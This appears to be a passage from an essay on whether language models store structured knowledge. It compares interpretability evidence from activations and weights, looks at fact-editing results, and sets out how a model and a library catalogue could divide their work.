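Some critics compare language models to blurry copies of the web, produced by compression that loses detail. Yetman replies that compression may be how a model forms representations, so the comparison is compatible with his view. The archive and the map are both much smaller than a list of everything one can derive from them, but the archive saves space because spellings repeat, while the map does so because places lie on a surface. How much structure a model's compression produces depends on which regularities the model has found.

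### Which criteria the evidence meets

The evidence is better for knowledge in use than for knowledge in storage.

| Criterion | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable parts | Met for many concepts, such as "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Met for some routines, such as the 28 neurons that add in Llama-3.1-8B, but disputed for single facts |
| Systematic recombination | Met for people and places in Pythia and LLaMA models | Often fails for facts from fine-tuning, which models may retrieve in only one direction |
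| Change one at a time | Partly met, since swaps in Claude often changed only the intended answer | Partly met in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with side effects on similar facts |
| Effects follow content | Met in 70% of hidden-step swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, less often in broader tests | Met for rewordings of an edited fact, but often not for its consequences |

Some of the difference between the columns may come from the age of the models. The best evidence on activations comes from commercial models from 2025, whose internals Anthropic's researchers could inspect. The experiments on editing weights mostly used open models from 2019 to 2021. Larger models might store facts more systematically, or current editing methods might be too crude to reveal how those models store them.

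The two columns also aren't independent, because the weights produce the activations. Whenever Claude represents "spider" while answering a question about legs, its weights have supplied the concept in a form that later layers can use. The weights therefore resemble the archive together with the program that unpacks it, except that the model retrieves only what a question requires. Some of the model's knowledge is clearly structured if knowledge belongs to this whole process, but the case is much weaker if it belongs to the stored numbers alone.

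People who agree on all these results can still disagree about whether to use the word "structured". Someone who requires visible parts will call the matrix [0.96 0.28; −0.28 0.96] unstructured, while someone who accepts recoverable parts will call it structured, although both make the same predictions about it. The dispute about whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, which Budding deliberately sets aside, is similar. Much of the dispute between Fodor and Pylyshyn and those who think a network can implement symbols is also of this kind.

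Other disagreements concern facts that experiments could settle. Researchers could teach a model that a landmark has moved and count how many of the facts that follow from the move it also updates. They could test whether one change to the weights corrects a fact in both directions or whether each direction needs a separate change. They could check whether a model that has learned a routine in one subject uses the same neurons for it in another, as Llama does when it adds months and plain numbers. A critic who expects failures on these tests is making a claim about language models, and results from stronger models could prove it wrong.

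### Different jobs for different stores

Someone choosing a system for a hospital or a library may not need to decide whether knowledge held in weights counts as structured. In 2023 Fabian Suchanek, who helped create the knowledge base YAGO, and Anh Tuan Luu argued that language models and structured stores complement each other and will probably continue to coexist.

A library could divide work between its catalogue and a language model. The catalogue can count exactly how many books the library owns from before 1900, record that someone has just borrowed one, and delete a former member's address. These tasks need complete lists, immediate updates and reliable deletion, which are hard to get from weights. But the catalogue can't help a reader who remembers only that a novel was about a lighthouse and had a sad ending, unless a librarian recorded both details. The model can suggest titles,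 turn the reader's description into a catalogue search, and explain the results.

Combining a language model with a catalogue creates new problems. The model may turn a question into the wrong query, in which case the catalogue returns an exact answer to a different question. The model may also answer from its weights instead of using the catalogue. The catalogue contains only what people or programs have entered, and using a language model to fill it introduces the model's errors, as happened with the knowledge base extracted from GPT-4o-mini. Putting a model's statements into rows makes them easy to find and correct, but someone still has to check which ones are true.
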